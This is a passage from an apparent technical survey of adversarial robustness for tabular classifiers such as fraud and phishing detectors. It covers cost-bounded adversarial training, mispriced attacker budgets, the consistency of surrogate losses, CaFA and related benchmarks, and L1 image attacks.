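| Random forest | 83.6 / 48.0 | 81.0 / 81.0 | 72.3 / 42.8 | 65.8 / 65.8 | 78.0 / 55.2 | 73.4 / 66.7 |
| LightGBM | 81.2 / 53.9 | 79.3 / 78.5 | 74.1 / 49.2 | 68.1 / 67.5 | 83.1 / 69.9 | 79.6 / 72.5 |
| Boosted stumps | 66.9 / 44.7 | 66.3 / 66.3 | 74.1 / 46.8 | 68.1 / 67.7 | 82.1 / 70.9 | 80.6 / 71.4 |
| CatBoost | 76.5 / 51.1 | 76.1 / 72.0 | 74.4 / 48.2 | 67.2 / 67.2 | 83.3 / 71.7 | 79.7 / 71.9 |

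Results were best on IEEE-CIS, where the random forest gained 33 points under attack and lost 2.6 without one. Its 81.0% was also well above the Cat-PGD network's 72.6%. On BAF, the gains were about 20 points and the losses 6 or 7. On Credit, only the random forest gained much, while CatBoost gained 0.2 points and lost 3.6.

Where the two numbers in a pair are equal, the attack didn't reduce accuracy, probably because of the merging step. Blanking the changeable features gives the same protection, but the 2023 paper, unlike the 2022 one, doesn't report a blanked model for comparison. On IEEE-CIS, a thief with $10 can't buy a card, so the embeddings can preserve card-type information that blanking would destroy. It is unknown how much of the forest's 81.0% depends on that information.

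Two older methods for robust trees did worse. Random forests trained with Robust Trees, the method for L∞ limits, reached 69.0% under attack on IEEE-CIS and 61.3% on BAF. Stumps trained against an L1 limit scored 11.1% on IEEE-CIS, below even the undefended stumps. Neither method accounts for the attacker's prices, so both protect cheap and expensive fields alike. The L1 method also took 233 minutes on IEEE-CIS, while the embeddings and the stumps together took less than 10.

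Kireev and colleagues also tested the embedding design on BAF. Stumps with embeddings from ordinary adversarial training reached at most 55.1% accuracy under attack, however aggressively the embeddings were merged. This is well below the alternating method's best result of 70.9% and the 67.7% in the table. Replacing TabNet with FT-Transformer, a newer network, raised accuracy under attack by 1.3 to 3.9 points for all four kinds of trees, so the benefit isn't limited to TabNet.

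### Misjudged budgets and prices

All these defences need a price list and a budget, and the defender may get either wrong. In the 2022 experiments, attackers with $1,000 made high profits against a network trained to resist attackers with $10. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of neural networks for tables, found a similar failure when the attacker's limit was a distance. On a dataset of web addresses, adversarially trained TabNet networks fell to 0% accuracy when the attacker's L2 limit rose from the standard 0.5 to 5. Networks that had also trained on synthetic data stayed above 40%.

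Misestimating every price by the same factor has the same effect as misestimating the attacker's budget, because halving every price doubles what the attacker can buy. If a defender trains against a $10 budget but overestimates every price a hundredfold, an attacker with $10 can buy what the defender thought would take $1,000.

Kireev and colleagues' answer is that a lower bound on the attacker's costs is enough, since higher real prices only make evasion harder. The argument is valid, but it demands more than it seems to:

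- The bound has to hold for every change. One overlooked cheap method, such as a seller who gives away stolen cards to attract customers, is enough to break it.
- The defender also needs an upper bound on the attacker's budget. For a profit-seeker, this means overestimating the gain and underestimating the minimum profit.
- The classifier must really resist every change that is affordable at the estimated prices, and training with PGD doesn't guarantee that.

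A bound can also be so low that the defence is no longer worth having. If attackers could realistically get cards for free, the safe price to assume for a card is zero, and the detector has to ignore the card type. The 2022 relaxation has the same drawback on a smaller scale, because it prices every email domain like the cheapest one.

Errors in relative prices are harder to assess, because neither paper trained a model on one price list and attacked it with another. The 2022 paper describes its method's dependence on correct costs, budgets and gains as its main limitation and calls for more work on it. The 2023 paper treats incorrect cost models as out of scope.

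The closest available test, by Allagan and colleagues, concerns phishing detectors without adversarial training. It measured how the minimum cost of evasion depends on the cost assigned to changing each feature. Costs were in units of effort, with 1 or 2 units for changes to a page's appearance or certificate and 4 or 8 for changes to things like the age of the domain. The median minimum cost was 2. Doubling the lower costs raised it to 4, and quadrupling them raised it to 8. Halving or doubling the higher costs made no difference, because the lowest-cost attacks hardly ever used those features. Random errors of up to 20% in every cost also left the median at 2.

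A defender should therefore focus on assigning the right costs to the cheapest changes. But this finding comes from models that attackers could fool at low cost. If training stops low-cost attacks from working, attackers will turn to more expensive changes, and errors in the costs assigned to those will start to matter.

Allagan and colleagues also tried removing features. They kept eight of the original 30. Most of the eight have a high cost to change, but the site's security certificate has a low one. The median cost of evasion stayed at 2, and nearly every lowest-cost attack began with the certificate. Removing features gives full protection only if all the low-cost ones are removed.

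### Little independent reuse

Few researchers reused either training method in 2025 or 2026, and no independent group is known to have replicated either one. The 2023 paper includes a rerun of the 2022 method as a baseline, but the two papers share two authors.

Recent benchmarks mostly do not test attackers with a spending limit. *TabularBench* sets its budgets as L2 distances. *TabAttackBench* (He and colleagues) compares standard attacks from image research and reports that most of them hardly change categorical features, even on datasets where such features dominate. Those attacks would therefore be a poor test of a defence against thieves who change categorical features such as the card or email domain.

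Zeng and colleagues came closest to the original setting in August 2026, with fraud detectors trained on IEEE-CIS. They limit the attacker to an L∞ change of 0.1 on rescaled features, and call this limit a stress test, not a model of economic cost. They leave monetary and profit-based budgets to future work and cite neither of the two papers. Their results offer only indirect support for adversarial training. When the attacker could change only the permitted fields, adversarial training raised the area under the precision-recall curve (a measure of how well a detector ranks fraud above honest payments) from 0.412 to 0.453. The gain is modest, given three runs per model and a spread of 0.02 to 0.03 between runs.

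One obstacle to reuse is setting the prices. *CaFA* describes the 2022 idea of cost as close to its own, but argues that someone has to define a financial cost for each feature by hand, so applying the method to a new field requires an expert. Another obstacle is missing code. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers, found public code for only 21 of 61 attacks, and lists the 2022 graph search among those without any. The code for the 2023 paper is public and includes the full price lists, so other groups could rerun those experiments with the same prices or different ones.

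## 2020 to 2026: what optimising a surrogate loss guarantees

In cost-bounded training, the attacker and the defender both optimise cross-entropy, although the attacker's goal is to cause an error and the defender's is to prevent one. Substituting cross-entropy for the error is harmless for the attacker when there are two classes, but it can fail when there are three or more. It can fail for the defender even with two classes.

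### An attacker facing two classes

With two classes, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy finds an error if one exists within the attacker's budget. The earlier argument for this works for any loss h(m) that rises with the margin m(x'). Suppose that x* has the highest loss of any input within the budget, and that some input x' within the budget evades the classifier.

1. h(m(x*)) ≥ h(m(x')), because no affordable input has a higher loss than x*.
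2. m(x*) ≥ m(x'), because h rises with the margin.
3. m(x') is past the threshold, so m(x*) is too, and x* also evades the classifier.

If nothing affordable evades the classifier, x* fails, but so would any other affordable attack. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) state the same fact as an identity in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*: the highest loss within reach is the loss at the highest margin within reach. They consider an L2 limit, but the argument doesn't depend on which inputs the attacker can reach, so it also applies to a price list. It holds for any threshold too, so the best attack on a bank that flags payments scoring above 0.02 is also the best attack on one that flags those scoring above 0.5.

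The loss does have to keep rising as the fraud score falls to the threshold and past it. If it stopped rising once the score fell below 0.7, the $0.30 disguise (score 0.65) and the $20 card (score 0.40) would have the same loss, and a thief with $20 might choose the disguise, which fails.

Against a fraud detector, then, failed attacks come from the search and not from the choice of cross-entropy as the goal.

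### Three or more classes

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right class, while a classifier makes an error when any wrong class has a higher probability. With two classes, the probability of the right class is enough to determine whether there is an error, but Robey and colleagues give an example in which it isn't. With ten classes and natural logarithms, the example is as follows.

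| | Right class | Strongest rival | Other eight classes | Cross-entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.101 | 0.100 | about 0.100 each | 2.29 | right |
| Input B | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0 | 0.70 | wrong |

An attacker who can reach both inputs and maximises cross-entropy will choose A and miss the error at B. As the gaps between the classes shrink, A's loss approaches ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and B's approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In general, when a classifier with K classes is correct, it gives the right class a probability above 1/K, so the loss is below ln K. When it is wrong, the right class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2. These limits coincide for two classes, but with ten, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 could come from either a correctly classified or a misclassified input.

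The problem can arise even with a linear classifier. Robey and colleagues use one with two features and three class scores, (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The input is (0, −1), the correct class is the first, and the attacker can move the input by an L2 distance of up to 0.8.

| Attacker maximises | Change | Scores | Cross-entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.80) | (0.20, 0, 0) | 0.97 | right |
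| Margin | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | wrong |

The cross-entropy attacker narrows the gap between the right class's score and those of both wrong classes but closes neither, while the margin attacker concentrates on one wrong class and gets it to score higher than the right class.

On real image classifiers, the effect seems modest. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) ran the same gradient search with cross-entropy and with a rescaled margin on one network for each of three datasets. The margin lowered accuracy more than cross-entropy did, by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 2.0 points on ImageNet (1,000 classes). Some of this difference may come from better gradients rather than a different maximum.

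### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues' remedy is to let the attacker maximise the margin and the defender minimise cross-entropy. The attacker's problem, in terms of the logits Z, is to

maximise Z_j(x') − Z_y(x') over every allowed x' and every wrong class j.

If the highest value is positive, some wrong class beats the right one at the input that produces it, so the attacker has found an error. If it is negative, the right class wins at every allowed input, so no error exists. A value of zero is a tie. This continuous problem is therefore equivalent to the yes-or-no one. Robey and colleagues state the result for a norm limit, but their proof doesn't use the norm, so the result also holds for a budget in dollars.

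Their algorithm, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), works as follows.

1. Make one copy of the input for each wrong class.
2. At each step, move copy j to raise Z_j − Z_y, then project it back into the allowed set.
3. After the last step, keep the copy with the highest margin.
4. In training, update the classifier to lower the cross-entropy on that copy.

With ten classes this takes nine searches per input instead of one.

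In 2023, Robey and colleagues ran BETA on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available. With 30 steps and one starting point, it measured accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's in about a fifth of the time. But it did not beat the targeted attack already included in AutoAttack on any of the nine networks when that attack was also given 30 steps. The results are therefore better evidence for attacking one wrong class at a time than for BETA in particular.

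Robey and colleagues also report that training with BETA eliminated robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test data peaks and then falls as training continues. With ordinary 10-step PGD training, accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 46.7% at its best to 39.9% at the end. With BETA training, it fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. But BETA has little advantage if the defender stops training at the best point. Under a stronger version of PGD, the best PGD-trained network scored 44.4% and the best BETA-trained one 44.3%.

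They attribute robust overfitting to the mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kireev and colleagues saw a similar fall in robustness with a two-class fraud detector, where replacing cross-entropy with the margin would not have changed the worst-case attack.

### One budget for many inputs

The two-class proof assumes that each input has its own budget. Suppose a gang has $0.10 in total to disguise two payments, which score 0.45 and 0.58. A new device costs $0.10 and lowers one payment's score by 0.10. The payment at 0.45 already passes, so the gang should disguise the other. But maximising the average cross-entropy would select the payment at 0.45, because lowering its score to 0.35 raises its loss by 0.36 bits, while lowering 0.58 to 0.48 raises the other's loss by only 0.27 bits.

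*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) found this waste in attacks on graph neural networks. Such a network labels the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using information from each node's neighbours. The attacker can add or remove a limited number of links across the whole graph. Cross-entropy often rose during an attack while accuracy stayed the same, because the attack spent most of its changes on nodes that the network already mislabelled.

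They argue that a loss for this attacker should have no slope once a node is wrong, and should otherwise be steepest for nodes close to the threshold. They compared several losses, including these four:

- **Cross-entropy** is steepest for nodes that are already wrong.
- **The capped margin**, min(margin, 0), stops at the threshold but has the same slope for every correct node. In the worst case it spends everything on confident nodes and flips none of them.
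- **Masked cross-entropy** averages cross-entropy over correctly labelled nodes only.
- **The tanh margin**, tanh(margin), is steepest at the threshold and levels off on both sides.

The table shows accuracy after a greedy attack on Cora ML, a citation graph with about 2,800 nodes. The attacker could change the given share of the links. Before the attack, the model was 82.7% accurate.

| Loss | 1% of links | 5% | 10% |
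|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.4% | 77.1% | 73.6% |
| Capped margin | 81.4% | 75.7% | 70.9% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 79.5% | 71.3% | 64.1% |
| Tanh margin | 80.1% | 71.7% | 65.3% |

With 10% of the links, masked cross-entropy did twice as much damage as ordinary cross-entropy, 18.6 points against 9.1.

In PGD attacks, however, masking hardly helped. Once a node is misclassified, it no longer contributes to the gradient, but the projection keeps shrinking every change to stay within the budget, including the change that caused the misclassification. The node is then classified correctly again, and its predicted label keeps flipping back and forth. The tanh margin avoids this because it still rewards moving a node a little past the threshold, and it was the strongest of the losses for PGD at small budgets.

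Geisler and colleagues prove that a greedy attack with a suitable loss flips as many nodes as possible, provided that the nodes don't affect each other and the budget needed to flip a node depends only on its margin. The second condition fails for payments whenever two with the same score cost different amounts to disguise.

An attacker who knows the least cost c* of causing an error on each input doesn't need a surrogate. Every error counts the same, so the gang should disguise payments in order of c*, lowest first, until the money runs out.

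Le and colleagues apply this idea to the Wasserstein attacker, whose average change across a dataset is limited. Their method collects candidate errors near each image, then solves a linear program to choose which ones to use. This gives a lower bound on the worst case, because the search may have missed closer errors. The method also gives a lower bound for other losses, such as cross-entropy.

An attacker can do far more damage when it can pool its budget across images. One CIFAR-10 network classified 84.6% of unaltered images correctly. Under AutoAttack, with the change to each image limited to an L∞ size of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, its accuracy was 55.5%. When only the average change across images had to stay within that limit, accuracy fell to 12.9%.

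### Ranking two imperfect classifiers

The defender has to compare classifiers, which is harder than attacking one. Suppose two fraud detectors each face 100 fraudulent payments, and the thieves have already made the best changes they can afford.

| | Scores after the attack | Payments missed | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 99 payments at 0.499, one at 0.999 | 99 | 0.993 |
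| Detector 2 | all 100 at 0.501 | 0 | 0.997 |

Judged by cross-entropy, the detector that misses nearly everything is better. It has one very confident correct answer, which outweighs 99 narrow errors.

Le and colleagues prove that, whatever the size of the attacker's limit, there are data on which cross-entropy gives a lower loss to a classifier that fails almost everywhere under attack than to one that never fails. The same is true of the margin and many related losses. They also prove that the only losses that always rank classifiers by their error under attack are the 0-1 loss and trivial variants, which multiply it by a positive number and add a constant for each label. Any surrogate with a useful gradient therefore ranks some pair of classifiers wrongly. Both theorems cover pooled budgets and separate limits for each input.

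The detectors in the table are extreme cases, but Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy had the higher error rate under attack. A defender choosing between finished models, or between stages of one training run, should compare their error rates under attack rather than their losses.

### Driving the loss to its minimum

A surrogate loss that ranks imperfect classifiers wrongly could still lead to the best classifier once it is fully minimised. A loss is **consistent** if driving its average to the lowest possible value also drives the error rate to its lowest possible value. In the adversarial version, the average loss and the error rate are both measured after the attacker has made the worst allowed change.

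Cross-entropy passes this test when some classifier makes no errors under attack. Base-2 cross-entropy is never below the 0-1 loss, so if its true worst-case average is 0.05, the attacker can fool the classifier on at most 5% of inputs. Making the scores of an error-free classifier more extreme can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so driving the loss to its minimum also drives the errors to zero.

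The problem arises when some errors are unavoidable. Suppose that 100 thieves use device A, 100 honest customers use device B, and a thief can switch devices for $0.10. No detector can classify more than half of the 200 payments correctly. If it passes B, every thief can get through by switching, and if it flags B, it stops every honest customer. A detector achieves the lowest possible average cross-entropy, 1, by scoring both devices at 0.5.

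If the detector scores A at 0.499 and B at 0.501, its average loss is 1.003, almost the minimum. But the thieves on A pass without changing anything and the detector flags every honest customer, so it is wrong on all 200 payments. Moving the scores closer to 0.5 brings the loss as close to 1 as we like, but the error rate stays at 100%, twice the lowest possible. Cross-entropy is therefore not consistent for these data, although the two groups would be trivial to separate without an attack.

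Any convex loss, meaning one whose slope never falls as the margin rises, fails in the same way. Cross-entropy is one example. For a convex loss h and a margin m, the average of h(m) and h(−m) is never below h(0), so when fraud and honesty are equally likely, a score at the threshold gives an expected loss as low as any other score. This does no harm in ordinary classification, because both decisions are then wrong equally often. But if scores differ even slightly around the threshold, an attacker can exploit the difference by moving everyone to the wrong side.

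The cure is a loss that penalises sitting at the threshold:

min over m of ½ [h(m) + h(−m)] < h(0).

The shifted sigmoid, h(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m − τ)) with τ > 0, meets this condition. For τ = 1, a detector's average loss is 0.73 if it scores both devices at the threshold, and close to 0.50 if it confidently flags both or confidently passes both. Without the shift, the average is 0.50 at every score, so the condition fails.

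### What the theorems prove

Researchers often start with **calibration**, which is consistency checked at a single input that may carry either label. The two are equivalent in ordinary two-class classification with no restriction on the classifier, but not under attack, because the worst-case loss on one input then depends on the scores of nearby inputs.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied linear classifiers in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers of any form in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) then studied consistency rather than calibration. All of these results are for two classes.

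| | Classifiers | Attacker's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | linear | L2 | No convex loss is calibrated, but some non-convex ones are |
| Awasthi and colleagues | linear, generalised linear, one-layer networks | L2 | Calibration doesn't guarantee consistency, and no continuous loss is consistent for all data |
| Meunier and colleagues | any | a distance | For ordinary decreasing losses, the condition above decides calibration |
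| Frank and Niles-Weed | any | a norm | The same condition decides consistency for all data |

Bao and colleagues originally wrote that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi and colleagues found a counterexample, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a correction that also fixed their definition of calibration. Their main results still held, with minor changes.

The last column also seems contradictory because the two theorems cover different sets of classifiers. Frank and Niles-Weed allow any function, and their theorem makes the shifted sigmoid, which is continuous, consistent for all data. Awasthi and colleagues look for the best classifier within a restricted family, such as linear models with weights of a fixed size. A real neural network is also a restricted family, so Frank and Niles-Weed's more encouraging theorem applies to it only as an idealisation. Awasthi and colleagues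 do prove consistency for some losses and families under extra conditions, for example that the family contains a classifier with the lowest possible surrogate loss.

The third dispute is about ties, where a score falls exactly at the threshold. Bao and Awasthi count a tie as an error whichever label is right. Meunier and colleagues object that this would make convex losses inconsistent even without an attacker. If a single input carries both labels equally often, a score at the threshold minimises every convex loss, yet this rule counts it as wrong 100% of the time, while assigning it to either class would be wrong 50% of the time. Meunier and colleagues instead assign ties to one class, as fraud detectors do. Convex losses are still inconsistent under attack with this definition, so the main negative result doesn't depend on how ties are counted.

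### When cross-entropy is good enough

We can learn little about a particular dataset from a theorem about all possible data. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) builds on an earlier result that, if the data have a smooth density, a convex loss such as cross-entropy is consistent exactly when the best classifier under attack is essentially unique. Essentially unique means that any rule lying between two best rules is also a best rule. The device example fails this condition because flagging both devices and flagging neither are both best, with 50% errors, but flagging only B lies between them and is wrong every time.

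An example from Frank shows how the consistency of cross-entropy depends on the attacker's limit. Suppose a single number describes each payment, and fraudulent and honest payments are equally common and normally distributed with the same spread and means 1 apart. The best attack moves each group towards the other by the full limit. If the limit is below 0.5, the two groups stay distinct and cross-entropy is consistent. At 0.5 or above, the attacker can make them overlap completely, and cross-entropy is no longer consistent.

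Frank also bounds how fast the error falls as the loss approaches its minimum. The bound has the form

excess error under attack ≤ K × excess surrogate loss,

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. For the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, K is about 11 for any data, so a classifier within 0.01 of the lowest loss is within about 11 percentage points of the lowest error. For cross-entropy, K depends on how evenly the best attack mixes the two classes. If the probability of fraud after the attack is never between 1/4 and 3/4, K is about 14 in base 2. As that gap closes around 1/2, K grows without limit. Frank notes that these constants may not be the best possible.

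The two-device example shows that clear-cut data can still give an ambiguous result after the attack. It helps that real fraud is rare. If only 3.5% of the customers in the example were thieves, honest customers would still far outnumber them on device B after every thief had switched to it, so passing B would be clearly best and there would be no tie. Balancing the training data so that half the payments are fraudulent, as Kireev and colleagues did in their 2023 experiments, can bring the tie back.

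### From distance limits to cost limits

Almost all of these theorems assume that the attacker can move a fixed distance in any direction. Some also hold for an attacker with a spending limit and a different cost for each change, because their proofs don't depend on the shape of the set of allowed changes.

| Result | With a general cost limit |
|---|---|
| With two classes, the highest loss finds an error if there is one | holds |
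| With any number of classes, the highest margin does too | holds |
| The average worst-case loss, in base 2, is at least the error rate under attack | holds |
| No convex loss is consistent for all data | holds, by the device example |
| The ramp loss is consistent for all data | holds, by the argument below |
| Every loss that meets the threshold condition is consistent | proved for norm limits |
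| Cross-entropy is consistent if the best classifier is essentially unique | proved for norm limits and data with a density |

The **ramp loss** equals 1 for every wrong answer and falls in a straight line to 0 as the right class's lead grows to some value ρ:

h(m) = min(1, max(0, 1 + m/ρ)).

The ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss. The two are equal for a classifier whose scores all lie at least ρ from the threshold, and any classifier can be given such scores without changing its decisions. The lowest average ramp loss under attack therefore equals the lowest error rate under attack. A classifier within 0.01 of that lowest ramp loss is within one percentage point of the lowest error rate, whichever inputs the attacker can reach.

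The last two rows of the table are harder to extend. Their proofs rely on a theorem that lets the attacker and the defender swap the order in which they move. Frank uses this theorem for norm limits. Meunier and colleagues work with more general distances, but a distance must be the same in both directions, and prices can differ by direction. Some of their results also need a point halfway between any two inputs. Categorical data lack these midpoints and have no density.

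The ramp loss is flat wherever the classifier is wrong, so a payment that gets past the detector contributes no gradient to training, which is the problem surrogate losses were meant to solve. The shifted sigmoid has a slope everywhere, but almost none for payments that the detector confidently passes. Cross-entropy is steepest on those payments, which makes it much easier to train with, even though it lacks the guarantee.

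## 2024 to 2026: costs estimated from data, and attacks that must obey data rules

The 2022 method sets its budget in money, so someone has to price every change by hand, one feature at a time. *CaFA*, a 2024 attack on neural networks, computes costs automatically from the data instead. It also learns from the data which records are possible.

### A cost without a price list

CaFA looks for an input that the network mislabels, that obeys a set of data rules, and whose cost is within a budget. This is the cost-bounded objective, with the rules describing the feasible set. The cost has two parts. First, no numeric feature may move by more than 1/30 of its range Rᵢ:

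|xᵢ' − xᵢ| / Rᵢ ≤ 1/30.

For example, if ages in the table run from 18 to 98, an age can change by 2.7 years. Second, the attack tries to change as few features as possible. Switching to any other category counts as one change.

The attack is a modified form of PGD.

1. Move each numeric feature along the gradient, with a step size proportional to its range.
2. Round whole-number features, and give each categorical feature the single value that the gradients so far favour most. The attacker therefore never holds half a card.
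3. Bring every numeric feature back within its limit. Stop if the network is wrong, and otherwise return to step 1.
4. After a success, freeze the feature that helped least, judged by its gradient times its change divided by its range. Run the attack again without it, and repeat until the attack fails.
5. Repair any violations of the data rules.

The rules are denial constraints, which list combinations of values that can't occur together. For example, a web address can't contain more digits than it has characters. An existing program, FastADC, mines such rules from the training data and allows a violation rate of up to 1%, so a few malformed records don't prevent it from finding a useful rule. For the repair in step 5, a logic solver keeps most of the altered record fixed and searches for values of the remaining features that satisfy all the rules.

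Mined rules reject some genuine records and miss some corrupted ones. On a bank marketing dataset, 88.3% of genuine records obeyed the 5,000 rules selected for CaFA, so almost one real customer in eight counted as impossible. The same rules caught 75.1% of deliberately corrupted records. An older method, Valiant's algorithm, produced 51,000 rules that 99.1% of genuine records obeyed, but those rules caught only 7.9% of the corrupted ones.

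### How well CaFA's attacks worked

The developers tested CaFA on data about phishing websites, bank marketing and census incomes. They counted an attack as a success only if it fooled the network and obeyed the rules. Successful attacks changed 15 to 30% of the features on average.

On phishing data under Valiant's rules, 87.6% of CaFA's attacks succeeded. Earlier researchers had reported at most 60% and concluded that data rules themselves make classifiers harder to fool. CaFA's result undermines that conclusion, but not all of the improvement comes from its design, because ordinary PGD with better settings reached 67.1%. Judging by the 7.9% from the bank data, Valiant's rules are also easy to satisfy.

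A harder test is to build a real object that matches the altered record. CaFA's developers took 11 phishing pages from a public archive and tried to turn CaFA's output into working pages. Six of the 11 (about 55%) then got past the developers' own detector. Adding the mined rules did not improve on the version that only kept the number of changes small, because the rules missed subtle relationships between features. Each page accounts for 9 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish methods with similar success rates.

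Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, also learn data rules automatically, but they measure effort by distance alone:

minimise ½‖δ‖₂² subject to g(x + δ) ≤ b and a wrong label,

where g(x) ≤ b expresses the rules. Their main attack looks for one change δ that works on many inputs at once. It succeeded 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points more often than the best earlier method and ran at least 45 times faster. An attacker who can reuse one recipe on every input also saves the work of designing a new one each time, which neither a distance nor a price per change takes into account.

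### Counting changes instead of dollars

CaFA's two measures are a proxy for effort. In the payment example, all three of the thief's changes are categorical, so the size limit never applies and only the count matters. As with Lowd and Meek's method for Boolean features, minimising the count can then lead the thief to buy one $20 card when a new device and email address would also work and cost $0.30 together.

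We can bound this error. Suppose every change costs between a and b, and the cheapest attack makes k changes. The cheapest attack then costs at least ka. The attack with the fewest changes makes at most k of them, so it costs at most kb, which is at most b/a times the minimum cost. For the payment prices, b/a is 200, so the bound is too loose to be useful. If all changes cost within a factor of two of each other, the attack with the fewest changes would cost at most twice the minimum, and counting changes would be a reasonable substitute for adding up their costs.

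Like any rescaling, the size limit is sensitive to extreme values, so one customer with an extreme income widens the range for everyone. It also allows equal increases and decreases, although one may be much harder to make than the other. However, CaFA reports that altering the phishing pages by hand did take less work when the changes were small and affected few features.

An automatic cost is therefore a reasonable way to compare many classifiers on data that nobody has priced. But a bank can't use it to determine whether a thief with $10 will evade its classifier, and it can rank two attacks in the wrong order when prices differ widely. A rough price list would be better, even if it only sorted changes into cheap and expensive.

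### What it costs to disguise a phishing site

Allagan and colleagues used such a rough list in March 2026, measuring cost in time. A change that the attacker can make within a day costs one unit, and one that takes several weeks costs four. They based the scale on measurements of real phishing campaigns, half of which lasted less than 21 hours and 95% of which ended within 72 hours. Most phishers therefore can't use a site that has to look months old, unless they can buy one.

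Each of the 30 features is −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate), and the attacker can only raise a feature. Each level costs 1 unit for surface features, such as the form of the web address, 3 for features such as the length of the domain's registration, and 4 for features such as the domain's age or traffic. Uniform-cost search finds the exact minimum cost for each site. The table shows the results for 300 phishing sites that all four classifiers had caught.

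| Classifier | Accuracy | Median least cost | Middle half of costs | Edits on the top three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 82% |

An attacker could disguise about three quarters of the sites with a budget of 2 and nearly all of them with a budget of 4. Evading the more accurate classifiers took hardly any more budget. At a budget of 2, a greedy attacker limited to 50 test queries left at most 8 percentage points more sites blocked than the exact search did.

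The attacks concentrate on a few influential features with low edit costs. Against gradient-boosted trees, they most often changed where a page's links point, the state of its security certificate and where its forms send data.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that the choice of classifier can't raise the cost of evasion above a floor. They prove that if a share α of the detected sites can evade with one change at the lowest cost, then that is the minimum cost of evasion for at least a share α of them. This is true almost by definition, but α depends on the classifier, and one that ignored every low-cost feature would have an α of zero. All four classifiers in the study were trained on unaltered data, so the results show that ordinary training produces classifiers that rely on low-cost features, but not that training against attackers with a budget would fail too.

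Attackers don't necessarily need the features they prefer to change. When Allagan and colleagues moved the certificate into the middle cost group, the median cost with all 30 features stayed at 2, because attackers had other low-cost changes available. With a set of only eight features, where attackers had relied mainly on the certificate, the median rose from 2 to 3.

They also tried making the most expensive upgrades impossible. With the same eight features, 17 to 19% of sites could no longer evade the three tree-based classifiers at any cost up to 18. The median evasion cost for the remaining sites was still 2. The change did not help logistic regression, which every site could still evade.

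### Whether a total budget needs large changes

Image researchers asked a similar question in October 2026. Under an L1 limit, all changes draw on one total, and attacks usually spend it on a few pixels. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the total budget B and added a cap c on the change to each colour value:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and |δᵢ| ≤ c.

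In the terms of the payment example, this combines an additive total with a separate limit on every field.

Concentration was measured by the effective number of changed values, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂². For an image of a digit with 784 pixels, changing ten pixels from black to white gives 10, while spreading the same total change evenly over all the pixels gives 784.

They tested 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network. For each, they chose the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success. That cap was never above 32/255, about an eighth of the full range. With these caps, the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. The attacks could therefore have spread their budgets over more values with little loss of success.

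The cap must apply from the start of the attacker's search. Shirian and colleagues found that one attack succeeded on 3.8% of images when they ran it as usual and trimmed its large changes afterwards, but on 91.9% when they applied the same cap throughout the search, because the attack could then use the budget elsewhere.

Some attacks succeeded more often with a cap. On one ImageNet network, success rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. A cap only removes options, so a perfect search could never do better with one. The uncapped attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples it was allowed to use.

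On two networks adversarially trained against L∞ changes, the strongest L1 attack fell below 95% of its original success at every cap tested, but another attack kept at least 95% at one cap.

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, looked at where the attacker should spend a capped budget. They added a reward to the attacker's loss,

Σᵢ (Mᵢ − 1) |δᵢ|,

where Mᵢ measures how strongly the network reacts to location i and averages 1 over the image. The reward shifts spending from insensitive to sensitive areas without raising the total. Across ten robust networks, attacks succeeded 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points more often than the best comparable attack. The share of the budget spent on the most sensitive tenth of the image rose from about 11% to between 19 and 30%. A specialised L1 attack was still stronger in a separate comparison, so the reward mainly improves general-purpose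 attacks.

These results probably don't carry over to fraud. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, many of which can substitute for each other, while the thief has only three fields to change. A thief with $20 who could spend at most $10 on any one field couldn't buy a card, and the payment that scores 0.90 would stay blocked. The reward also doesn't include prices. A version for fraud would have to divide sensitivity by cost, as the greedy search does when it rates changes by the drop in score per dollar.

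### Benchmarks that limit distance

Most recent work on tabular data still limits distance rather than cost. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) allow any change with an L2 size of up to 0.5 that obeys four kinds of rules: which features can change, their ranges, their types and the relationships between them. They knew of the 2022 proposal to use costs, but chose L2 because it was the most established measure and nobody had compared the alternatives with each other or with human judgement. They also built TabularBench.

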